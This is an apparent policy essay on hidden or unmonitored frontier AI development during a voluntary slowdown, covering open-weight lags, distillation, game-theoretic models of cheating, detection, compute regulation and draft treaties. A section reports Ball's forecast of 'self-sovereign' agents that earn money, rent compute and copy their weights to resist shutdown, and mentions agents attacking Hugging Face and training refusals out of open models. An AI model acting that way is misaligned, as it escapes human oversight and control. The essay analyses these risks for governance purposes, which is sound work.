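Someone who uses a model through its developer's website sends every question to the developer's machines. The developer can keep a record, refuse to answer, close the account or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this when someone runs a downloaded open-weight model. An evaluator could test the original weights before publication, but not the thousands of versions that other people might make from them.

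How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best of them trail the best closed models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. These figures are a little lower than the six and a half months by which Chinese models trail American ones in the 80,000 Hours comparison, but they measure a different gap. All such estimates also depend on which tests are used.

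If the gap stays the same, it also indicates how long a developer's safeguards can protect the public from a new ability. Suppose a closed model learns to break into a certain kind of network, and its developer blocks such requests. Four to seven months later, people may be able to download a model with the same ability and train the refusals out of it. The delay gives the network owners some time to make repairs. Confirmation of the Gemini intrusions also took about four months, so by the time the public first hears of a fault in a closed model, a downloadable model could have a similar one.

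The published gap between closed and open-weight models counts only released models. If a firm uses a model for six months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the real gap is ten months. Developers of open-weight models may also have stronger systems in-house, which would narrow the gap.

Under a freeze, the frontier would stay where it was while downloadable models kept improving. Once those models caught up, anyone with enough chips to train one further could work at the frontier unobserved. The models might catch up after four months or much later, depending partly on how much their developers learn from the closed models ahead of them.

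### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, collects its answers and trains the student to predict them, using the same process of prediction and correction as ordinary training. This gives the student clear worked examples of the tasks it is meant to learn. Such examples are scarce on the internet and expensive to commission from experts.

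The student can learn faster if its developer also sees how likely the teacher thought each possible word was. Suppose the teacher gives three candidates for the next word probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Training then adjusts the student's probabilities, *q*, to bring them closer to the teacher's, *p*, by reducing the sum

Σ *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

which is zero only when all of them match. A written answer reveals just the one word that the teacher happened to choose. A developer who can see only the text therefore needs many answers to learn what the three numbers would have shown at once. A company distilling a competitor's commercial model will often be in this position.

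Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, requires access to the other model. Stix and colleagues therefore think that keeping a model internal would hold competitors back. A pause at the frontier might slow followers for the same reason. American agencies accuse some Chinese companies of distillation, but nobody outside those companies knows how much of their progress depends on it.

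A simple model shows what difference the answer makes. Say that a follower is four months behind and currently advances as fast as the leaders, so that the gap is stable. A share *a* of its pace comes from its own research and the rest from imitation. As the gap closes, there is less left to imitate, and the contribution from imitation falls in proportion. If the leaders stop completely, the follower draws level after

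4 × ln(1 ÷ *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*) months

The table applies this to a full stop and to a slowdown in which the leaders halve their pace. Gaps are in months of normal progress.

| Share of the follower's pace from its own research | If the leaders stop | If the leaders halve their pace |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Level after 4.5 months | Level after about 10 months |
| 50% | Level after 5.5 months | The gap shrinks towards zero |
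| 20% | Level after 8 months | The gap settles at 1.5 months |
| 10% | Level after 10 months | The gap settles at 1.8 months |

A follower that relies mostly on imitation would never overtake leaders who went at half speed, because it would eventually slow to half speed too. The earlier example, in which a developer six months behind caught up within a year, assumed that the developer did all its own research. Even if the leaders stopped completely, a follower that caught up would have nobody left to imitate and would continue at a fraction *a* of its former pace.

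The shares are invented, and real imitation is more complicated. Followers also read published papers and hire the leaders' staff, and they could keep distilling existing models for some time after a pause began. A determined follower might respond by investing more in original research. Still, the calculation gives a reason to doubt that everyone behind the leaders gains a month for each month the leaders hold back.

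If the leading firms stopped releasing models but kept training them, which is roughly what Musk expects, followers would lose the models they learn from and the gap would grow. Withholding models is an effective way to hold back imitators, but it also makes internal development even harder to observe.

### Developers who signed nothing

Developers outside the White House Accord can still be visible. Microsoft was not one of the six companies that signed it, though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, is among the executives who say they support slowing down, according to NPR. Cohere, Perplexity and the institute backed by the United Arab Emirates did not sign either. All four have offices, investors and public websites, so anyone who wanted to examine their work would know where to go, but the Accord gives no promise that they would be let in.

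Most of these developers are behind the frontier, which limits the immediate danger. It is harder to tell how advanced Safe Superintelligence is, because it sells nothing that outsiders could test. Stix and colleagues infer from its plan to build only one product that it will very likely keep every earlier system in-house, perhaps including one as capable as a human. A company like this uses its systems internally and isn't bound by any agreement, and outsiders can follow little more than its fundraising and recruitment.

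Chinese developers usually publish their weights, but outsiders can learn little from a finished model about how the company trained it or whether the company has an unreleased model that is stronger.

Even less is known about classified state work. China's armed forces seem to be buying advanced American chips, but that doesn't mean they are training a frontier model. Outsiders can only guess whether any government is doing so in a classified programme.

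A state could also reach the frontier by taking over a company already there. Stix and colleagues mention in passing that AI firms might merge with government projects or come under partial state control, and they expect the dangers of internal use to remain much the same. If the government then classified the work and dismissed the outside evaluators, monitored development would immediately become unmonitored. The chips and staff could stay where they were, so satellite images would show nothing unusual.

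### A forecast of agents that pay for themselves

Ball has also forecast AI agents that answer to no company or government. In *on the loose*, a personal essay in Hyperdimensional, he predicts that some agents will eventually earn money, rent their own computing power and keep copies of their weights with several providers, so that shutting them down at one provider would not stop them. He calls these agents "self-sovereign", a term he takes from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song. Such an agent decides for itself what to do, pays its own bills, can move between providers, and adapts its behaviour and tools to its surroundings.

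Ball reasons that a capable agent with a long-term goal may rationally protect its computing power, money and passwords, because it would fail at the goal without them. The agent would not have to be conscious to do this. Developers are meanwhile giving agents some of the necessary skills, because customers want software that can work for a long time without help. Ball says he has also met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release such agents.

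Nothing in the essay shows that this has happened. Ball himself points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July kept running on OpenAI's machines. They did not copy their weights or try to obtain computing power elsewhere, and someone could have shut them down as a last resort.

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog written by Bank of England staff, also raises the possibility that an AI system with access to money could buy computing resources to replicate itself. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had already announced plans to build payments into AI agents' work. But an agent that spends its owner's money within a limit is still under the owner's control, and the owner can cancel the card.

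Cost is the main natural limit on these agents, as Ball recognises. If one copy of a strong model needs eight H100s, and each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the agent would have to earn $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year, to run continuously. Ball expects competition among agents to push the pay for ordinary online work down to subsistence, and he thinks many would turn to crime. He doesn't know whether there would be few of these agents or a vast number.

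At $2.50 per GPU-hour, renting 100,000 H100s for 90 days would cost $540 million. Self-funding agents could therefore do a great deal of harm without being able to afford to train a frontier model. They might instead modify an open-weight model, which costs much less.

Ball also thinks that banning all self-sovereign agents would drive harmless ones underground, by shutting them out of legal work and pushing them towards crime. He would rather give every agent a permanent identifier that links it to a responsible person or shows that it has none, and bar criminal agents from the legitimate economy. He would also end anonymous access to large-scale cloud computing. That would help only where providers checked their customers, and an agent that could move between countries would look for a country where they didn't.

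He calls the arrival of these agents inevitable, which is more than his argument supports. He gives no date or probability, and he accepts that working independently might not pay well enough for many of them to survive. His warning is still a forecast, but it deserves attention because his position at OpenAI gives him a good view of what agents can do.

### What is already happening

Internal use is the best-established kind of unmonitored work at the frontier. OpenAI has announced results from models stronger than the ones it sells, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say that AI now does part of their research. It is unclear from outside how much of this work embedded evaluators can see. People also modify open-weight models out of their developers' sight, but the models they start with are some months behind the frontier. Developers outside the agreements work openly, and most of them also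 trail the leaders. Permanent withholding of the best models, classified training at the frontier and agents that buy their own computing power all remain conjecture.

Restraint did not cause any of the established kinds of unmonitored work. OpenAI was using GPT-4 internally before its release in 2023, and companies were publishing model weights years before anyone drafted the Accord. A critic who blames a slowdown for internal use would have to show that firms now hold models back for longer than they used to. The most advanced unmonitored AI is most likely to be inside the firms that have promised to let evaluators in.

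## How the risk of secret work changes what firms will agree to

A firm considering slowing down has to guess what others are doing in secret. A rival that made the same promise might be secretly training a larger model in a well-known data centre, and a company or government that promised nothing might be closer behind than it appears. Two simple models from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, lead to different conclusions about how much this secrecy matters.

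### Two models of the choice

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does. So both break it, even though both would be better off if they both kept it. In the **assurance game**, each side prefers to keep the agreement if it is confident the other will. The table gives invented payoffs for one of two firms that have promised to hold back.

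| What this firm does | The other firm holds back | The other firm races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, in either game | 10 | 0 |
| Races, in the prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 4 |
| Races, in the assurance game | 8 | 4 |

The games differ only in what a firm gets by racing while the other holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma it gets 20, so it races even if it trusts its rival completely. In the assurance game it gets 8, which is less than the 10 for holding back, so its choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If *p* is the probability that the other firm holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds.

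Racing alone could be worth so little because the winner might lose control of what it builds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he thinks losing control is the most likely result of racing to superintelligence. Other people put the risk at only 10%, he said, but he finds even that scary. Suppose that racing alone is worth 20 to a firm that keeps control and −100 to one that doesn't. With a 10% risk of losing control, the average is 8, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The 4 for a general race already allows for this risk. The researcher Richard Ngo, whose criticism Kokotajlo described in the same interview, would not call it a race at all, because nobody would win it.

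Much of what the firms have said fits both games. Axios calls their situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because any firm that slows down alone risks defeat, but a firm that holds back alone also gets 0 in the assurance game. Altman's remark that pacing is "in everyone's interest" fits both games too, since in each the firms get 10 each if all hold back and only 4 if all race. Telling the games apart would require knowing whether a firm would still race if it were sure that its rivals were holding back.

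There is some evidence on whether firms are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, but it is mixed. Anthropic's current policy still allows for a pause when the company has a significant lead, which suggests that it would rather hold back when its position permits. OpenAI paused some of its own training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, without waiting for other firms to do the same. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators also fits an assurance game. However, these steps were either short or inexpensive. A long slowdown would cost far more, and Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. Musk's prediction that companies would continue their research but withhold the results fits the prisoner's dilemma better, because firms would look restrained while they kept racing.

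Any guess about whether the firms are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma would be worth little, but they may well be in each at different times. A pause of a few weeks after a frightening incident looks like an assurance game. A two-year slowdown just before AI can automate AI research might look like a prisoner's dilemma to a firm that expects to reach that point first.

### When breaking a promise pays

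Detection can change one game into the other. A firm has a reason to keep its promise if

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from the breach

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a firm gains 10 by racing while the other holds back (20 instead of 10). If the penalty for getting caught is 40, the firm no longer gains from a breach once the chance of detection exceeds 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. At 30%, the expected penalty is 12, which lowers the payoff from racing alone to 8, as in the assurance game. Even then, cooperation requires each firm to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will hold back, since nobody is likely to punish a breach when everyone has committed one.

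A 25% chance of detecting a breach is not very high, though the chance of detecting the historical weapons programmes over three years would have been slightly lower. Six independent checks would together have a chance of just over 25%, even if each had only a 5% chance of detecting a breach.

The condition also depends on when others discover the breach. If they stop the forbidden run before it produces anything, the firm loses its gain as well as bearing the cost, and the threshold falls from 25% to 20%. If they discover it after the firm has used the new model to get far ahead, the cost may shrink, since customers and governments might then depend on the firm. If the firm keeps a gain larger than the cost, no chance of detection is high enough to deter it. For example, a firm that expected a breach to give it the first AI able to improve itself might value the breach at 100, so even certain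 exposure at a cost of 40 would not deter it.

For an ordinary breach by a leading firm, 40 against 10 seems reasonable. The firm would lose the trust of customers and regulators, some of its staff would resign, and its rivals would stop holding back. These losses would be greatest for a company that has advertised its restraint.

None of this applies to a company that never promised anything. A Chinese developer that announces its next model is certain to be noticed, but it loses nothing because it has broken no promise. If a law or trade sanction set the penalty for exposure at, say, 5, deterring a gain of 10 would require a detection chance of 200%, which is impossible. Voluntary promises therefore restrain only the firms that sign them and care about their reputation.

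Governments can raise the cost for other governments. Kokotajlo describes a range of measures that the United States could take to slow China against its will, from strict export controls to cyber sabotage to military strikes. Private companies can do none of this, and Washington would hardly bomb a data centre to protect a promise among competitors. Nor would such threats work on everyone. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about deterrence between great powers, concedes that no one can reliably deter groups that are not states. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

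### How suspicion alone can end cooperation

In the assurance game, a firm stops cooperating when its confidence in the others falls below two thirds, whether or not anybody has cheated. With several firms, small doubts about each rival can be enough. Suppose there are five firms, a single breach spoils the agreement, and each firm is 90% sure of every other. Each firm then puts the chance that all four others keep their word at 0.9⁴, or 66%, just under the threshold, so all five would race even though each thought every rival was probably honest.

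Monitoring should help, but monitors make mistakes. Say that a firm has a 5% chance of secretly breaching the agreement in a given year. A test catches 80% of breaches, and it also raises a false alarm for 10% of honest firms. Out of 1,000 such cases:

- 50 firms are cheating, and the test catches 40 of them.
- 950 firms are honest, and the test wrongly flags 95 of them.

Of the 135 alarms, 40 are correct, so an alarm means a breach only about 30% of the time, although the test sounds quite accurate. Most alarms are false because honest firms are much more common than firms that cheat. Finding nothing is reassuring, because it lowers the chance of a breach from 5% to about 1%.

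After an alarm, then, the rivals should still be about 70% confident that the accused firm is honest, barely above the two thirds they need. If they had initially put the chance of a breach at 10% instead of 5%, the same alarm would have raised it to 47%, and they would have gone back to racing. Rumours of hidden laboratories can therefore do damage even if nobody finds one, because they make firms more suspicious before the next ambiguous sign appears.

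False alarms also add up. If five honest firms each take the test once a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An agreement that ended at the first alarm would last about two and a half years on average, even if no firm cheated.

Ignoring alarms would let a cheat explain away every anomaly as a technical fault. Punishing firms on an alarm alone is unfair and also weakens deterrence. Suppose the test catches 30% of cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest firms, and every flagged firm loses 40. Cheating then raises a firm's risk of punishment by only 20 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 8. The gain from cheating is 10, so a firm still gains by cheating even though the 30% detection rate is above the threshold.

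The obvious remedy is to check again before anyone reacts. If a second, independent test of the same quality also gave an alarm, the chance that a breach had occurred would rise from 30% to 77%. An embedded evaluator who can read the training records might settle the question. But the parties need to agree beforehand who investigates, what the accused party must show, and what happens if it refuses. Even detailed plans can leave this out. One critic of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, complains that it explains at length how each side could see and destroy the other's compute but has no actual decision procedures.

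Sometimes no test is available. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant imagined that researchers had found a way to build superintelligence with very little compute, and that both governments knew it. Each could then run such systems secretly. He thought the deal would survive only if each government feared losing control so much that it would refuse to run them even if it suspected the other of doing so. He called this "a significantly higher bar" than believing in the risk enough to sign a verifiable deal. It is also a stricter condition than the one in the assurance game, because restraint would have to be the better choice even without trust.

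### How long restraint can last against an outsider

Trust among the firms is no help against a developer who was never part of the agreement. Here the limit is arithmetic. Measure the leading firms' lead in months of normal progress, and count the normal pace as 1. The time until the outsider draws level is then

lead ÷ (outsider's pace − leading firms' pace)

If the leading firms are four months ahead, roughly the gap between the best closed and open-weight models, and an outsider works at half the normal pace, the firms can stop completely for 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 months before the outsider catches up. If they slow to a quarter of the normal pace instead, they have 4 ÷ (0.5 − 0.25) = 16 months. At half the normal pace, they never lose the lead. The second column below shows the results if the outsider is twice as fast.

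| Leading firms' pace | Outsider at half the normal pace | Outsider at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 8 months | 4 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 5.3 months |
| Half | No limit | 8 months |

An agreement to slow down lasts longer than an agreement to stop, and much longer when the outsider is slow. This is a reason to prefer slowing that doesn't depend on commercial convenience. When the outsider is fast, however, slowing to a quarter of the pace lasts only a little longer than a full stop.

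A leading firm that can't see the outsider doesn't know which column applies to it. If it thinks both are possible and won't accept being overtaken, it has to plan for the worse one, which leaves it 5.3 months instead of 16. The possibility of a fast hidden rival therefore shortens restraint even if no such rival exists, and this is probably the largest effect of hidden work on a voluntary slowdown. A firm that wants to keep a month's lead in reserve has even less time (12 months instead of 16 in the better case).

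Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at "something like six months", so he expects that the United States could slow down by only a few months on its own if it insisted on staying ahead. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this option "Burn the Lead". A six-month lead would lengthen the times in the first column to 12 and 24 months, which isn't much time for research that nobody knows how to finish.

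Several things could change the inputs:

- **The lead.** Unreleased models on either side could make the true gap longer or shorter than the published one.
- **The outsider's pace.** More chips, stolen weights or a government's money would raise it. Tighter export controls would lower it, as would the loss of newer models to imitate.
- **Automated research.** If the outsider's AI systems began to do its research and doubled the normal pace, a stop that began with a four-month lead could last only two months.

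The calculation also wrongly treats every month of delay as equally useful. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than how much relevant safety work gets done during it. He guesses that a well-run ten-year slowdown would give a 95% chance of a great future, compared with 50% for ten years of crude limits on compute and 20% for no slowdown. Nobody can check these numbers, but the reasoning is sensible. Researchers learn most from models similar to those they are worried about, so a firm that used up its lead too early would have studied the wrong systems. In the example, a firm at quarter pace for 16 months still makes four months of normal progress, so its safety researchers would have newer models to study than under a full stop.

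Secret work also threatens longer deals between governments. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* warns that the longer a complete pause lasts, the greater the risk that somebody secretly develops superintelligence.

### Capacity that builds up during a slowdown

A slowdown can make a later race faster than the one it prevented. Tom Davidson raises this objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under the plan, governments hold back software progress from about 2030 but let companies keep building data centres. By Davidson's reading of the plan's figures, the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. He calls this compute "dry tinder" because, if the deal collapsed, it would feed an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

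He uses an AI Futures Project estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes such an explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would make it 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040. Companies would also have published many algorithms that the deal banned anyone from using, so anyone who broke the deal could adopt them all at once.

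The fear this creates may destabilize a deal as much as the speed does. If a rival could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, waiting for proof would be very dangerous, and each side would be tempted to go first. In the deterrence condition, stored capacity raises the gain from a breach. If the gain started at 10 and doubled every year while the loss from being caught stayed at 40, the necessary chance of detection would rise from 25% to 50% after one year and 100% after two.

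These speeds are doubtful. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess, that ten times the compute makes research about three times faster, so a hundredfold increase would shorten a year of research to a little over a month. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed time no matter how many chips are available. If those steps made up a tenth of the year, the research would take at least about five weeks even with unlimited compute. That would still leave a government very little time to notice a breach, agree on what it means and respond.

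To address this problem, the Plan A team proposed what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The new data centres would have kill switches that both governments could use. America's would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China's would be in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy its own machines there before the other could seize them. Each would then fall back on an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage", roughly matching what it had before the deal. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe and says the deal could work without it, but with more risk. His co-author accepts that without such preparations, the stored compute could easily leave the world worse off than if there had been no slowdown.

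Davidson doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Detection might take days when hours mattered, and a cheat might have disabled the switches. But he worries most that the government that had been cheated would choose not to act. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own, and probably also the chip factories and robots needed for a quick recovery. It would also fall further behind. By the shares that Davidson quotes, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States under the deal in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both returned to cold storage. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about winning would leave the data centres standing and race. The threat is credible only if both governments remain convinced, through every change of leadership, that a fast race would probably end in disaster for everyone.

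The objection seems to me the stronger side of the exchange, although Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A and calls the objection serious but not fatal. Its weight depends on what would happen without the plan. If an uncontrolled explosion is coming anyway and will almost certainly kill everyone, speeding it up does little additional harm. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, the plan might create the danger it was meant to remove.

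His alternative is to limit new chips and factories and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if needed, whereas few would agree to scrap data centres worth trillions. One contributor to the scenario favours a similar variant and thinks that restricting the supply of compute could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Both versions give up Plan A's main advantage against hidden projects, because better algorithms leak to those projects in a way that chips don't. Planners therefore have to choose between increasing the gain from breaking the deal openly and giving more help to secret projects.

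*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats the collapse of an international slowdown deal as a greater danger than a hidden project. It cites an estimate of about 50% that the deal would break down or degrade seriously within ten years, and puts the risk that a hidden project overtakes the deal, or threatens to, at around 20%. If the two risks were independent, the deal would have about a 40% chance of avoiding both.

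The voluntary slowdown of 2026 has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Firms that train less ambitious models can still keep buying chips, and their commitments don't cover what happens to those chips if the slowdown ends. A year of slower development could leave every firm with more compute and a backlog of untried ideas. A firm is less tempted to divert chips that serve paying customers than idle ones, because it would lose revenue, but it could still move them to a training run within days.

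### When fear of hidden rivals helps

Hidden work makes cooperation harder, but it can also give competitors a reason to tell one another more. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* compares advanced chips with the material for nuclear bombs. The United States wants Russia to know where its bomb material is because neither country wants terrorists to get it. By the same reasoning, each great power benefits when its rival keeps good track of its chips.

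The comparison works well for criminals and small groups, whom both governments fear and neither controls, but badly for a secret state programme. Beijing may want to know which smugglers are diverting chips, but it has no reason to tell Washington how many chips its army has. Fear of a rival government's programme can also discourage cooperation. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that the fear of falling behind could make governments accept catastrophic risks.

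The case for sharing information is stronger among firms, because it can lengthen a slowdown. In the earlier example, a firm that didn't know how fast the outsider was moving could risk slowing to a quarter of the normal pace for only 5.3 months. If the firms pooled what they knew and found that the outsider was moving at half the normal pace, they could keep to that quarter pace for 16 months. Each firm probably has clues that the others lack, such as signs that an outsider has been distilling its models.

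Plan A would have companies publish nearly all their research, partly to weaken the motive for racing, because a discovery that every competitor can copy brings little profit. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives rough estimates of the price under three levels of openness.

| Openness | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public | Progress that hidden projects could use |
|---|---|---|
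| Companies publish their code and algorithms | 90% | 38% |
| Selected outsiders see them and release agreed reports | 40% | 24% |
| Nearly everything stays secret | 0% | 7% |

Leaks help a hidden project catch up sooner with firms that have slowed down. Suppose an outsider working alone and the leading firms all progress at half the normal pace. Without leaks, the outsider never catches up. If 38% of the leaders' progress also leaks to it, it gains 0.19 months on them every month and closes a four-month gap in 21 months. With a leak of 7%, it needs nine and a half years. The percentages are guesses and come from a scenario with much stricter rules than today's, but they suggest that firms worried about hidden rivals should share some kinds of information freely and guard others. Incident reports, test results and signs of diverted chips help the firms trust one another and are of little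 use to an outsider trying to build a better model. Firms should be more careful with training methods, which a hidden project would want most.

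## Rules that reach work outside a voluntary agreement

A voluntary promise binds only the firms that make it, and it gives nobody the right to search a building or fine a firm that breaks it. Governments can do both, and they can also make developers report large training runs, track chips, require cloud companies to check their customers, and protect whistleblowers. Some of these measures are already law, but the most ambitious are only draft treaties.

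### Laws that apply above a certain size

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

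The Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, including Chinese developers that signed none of the 2026 agreements. It is weaker on internal use, because its preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only helps engineers design its successor might well be exempt.

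California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use. Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow the Californian law closely, so it should cover internal use in much the same way. Illinois's SB 315 also covers developers according to size.

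The thresholds in such laws mostly address the common objection that the paperwork hurts small firms, because 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million in rented H100s at the $2.50 an hour used earlier. But California's revenue test also exempts a rich laboratory that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, would probably escape the duties on internal use even if it trained the largest model in the world. A test based on spending would cover it and still exempt small firms.

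These laws make it an offence to conceal work that a developer has to report, which gives investigators grounds to demand records. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the cost of a training run that triggers the law, while the European maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million. But none of the rules in Europe, California or New York limit how large a model a company may train, so a firm could break a promise to slow down and still obey all of them.

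Small groups that modify open-weight models usually fall outside these rules as well. Under Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the compute used to train the original.

### Chip registries and location checks

Plan A, the deal between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project recommends, would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and admit inspectors. Owners would need permission to resell chips, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains. Data centres that train models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed to be running.

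A register is useful only if the chips stay at their registered locations. A server at a known location can check this by sending a chip a message that only that chip can sign, and timing the reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has moved, because networks cause delays, and a missing reply shows only that something is wrong. Still, regular checks would probably have revealed much sooner that 50,000 processors were missing from Megaspeed's sites. In May 2025 members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported advanced chips.

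Chip registration mainly affects undeclared data centres and anyone who depends on new chips, including foreign governments and companies outside an agreement. It doesn't reveal what a registered chip is computing, and it misses chips hidden before it began.

Astral Codex Ten compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and the drug remains cheap. It guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in regulatory annoyance. Its first estimate was milder (40th to 75th), and a chip expert's was harsher (20th to 95th). The comparison is reassuring about paperwork, but the blog admits that doctors and patients put up with missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages.

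Outsiders could build a rough substitute without a new law. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, an online proposal named after anti-money-laundering checks, would combine company registers, customs data, building permits, electricity records and job advertisements to detect preparations for a large training run. Its author calls the idea "very raw", and nobody would be obliged to answer questions about the findings.

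### Identity checks by cloud companies

A developer without chips can rent them from a cloud company, often without explaining why. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

In January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration required chipmakers to identify their customers and to prove that those customers identify their own. Large chip buyers often rent out computing time, so the second requirement works as an identity check on cloud users. The rules came with a plan to sell certain chips to China and drew almost no public protest.

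Identity checks are most useful against small groups and foreign companies that rent computing power, and against the self-funding agents that Ball predicts. They do little about a secret breach by a leading firm, because the cloud provider already knows who the firm is. They do nothing about a government that owns its chips.

How much these rules reduce privacy depends on which customers they cover. Suppose a cloud company had to check only customers who spent more than $100,000 a month. At $2.50 an hour, that sum pays for about 55 H100s running continuously, which could perform roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP in a month. A customer just under the limit would need more than 14 years to reach the European threshold. Nearly all students and start-ups could remain anonymous, and the check would still cover anyone renting enough compute to train a large model.

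### Protecting and paying insiders

Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and an employee may be the only person able to expose a forbidden run in a well-known data centre. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. But it mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, and the first person to notice an undeclared data centre might be an accountant or an electrician. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, but breaking a voluntary promise usually doesn't break the law.

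Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would help employees anywhere in the United States, including those whom state laws don't cover.

Governments could also pay informants. The American securities regulator gives them 10% to 30% of the fines their reports lead to, if the fines exceed $1 million. The same percentages of California's maximum fine of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000, hardly enough to persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career. An informant could receive at least $60 million from a European fine of $600 million. A reward of that size would attract false accusations, so someone would have to investigate them before the accused firm's rivals reacted.

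Protection and rewards for whistleblowers work poorly against a secret state programme. The government that runs the programme also writes the secrecy laws, and an employee who talks may go to prison. A foreign government could offer money and asylum, but that would help only someone able to leave the country.

### A treaty that stops large training runs

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop frontier development worldwide, potentially for decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and supervision, and could use only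 methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models.

The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute that triggers California's reporting duties. Renting H100s to perform 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.7 million, and 10²² FLOP costs about $17,000. The ban would have stopped DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored site. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s perform

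16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

They would need only 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP but about five years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner could secretly carry out small runs that needed approval but could not easily reach the banned size.

Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would search for existing chips. Scher and colleagues reject registering only new chips because the danger depends on how many chips escape supervision, not on their share of the world's total. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a team member guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would remain unmonitored, which is at least 600 times the limit for a single cluster. The number should fall as chips wear out. Inspectors might run a closely supervised "shadow" project with the same amount of compute to estimate what the hidden chips could achieve. He has mixed feelings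 about this because the shadow project would itself develop the dangerous technology.

MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict chip factories more tightly than chips. Member countries could normally buy chips, but an earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, doesn't presume that they could buy chipmaking machines. Chips last a few years, while a country that built a factory and then left the treaty could make new chips for much longer.

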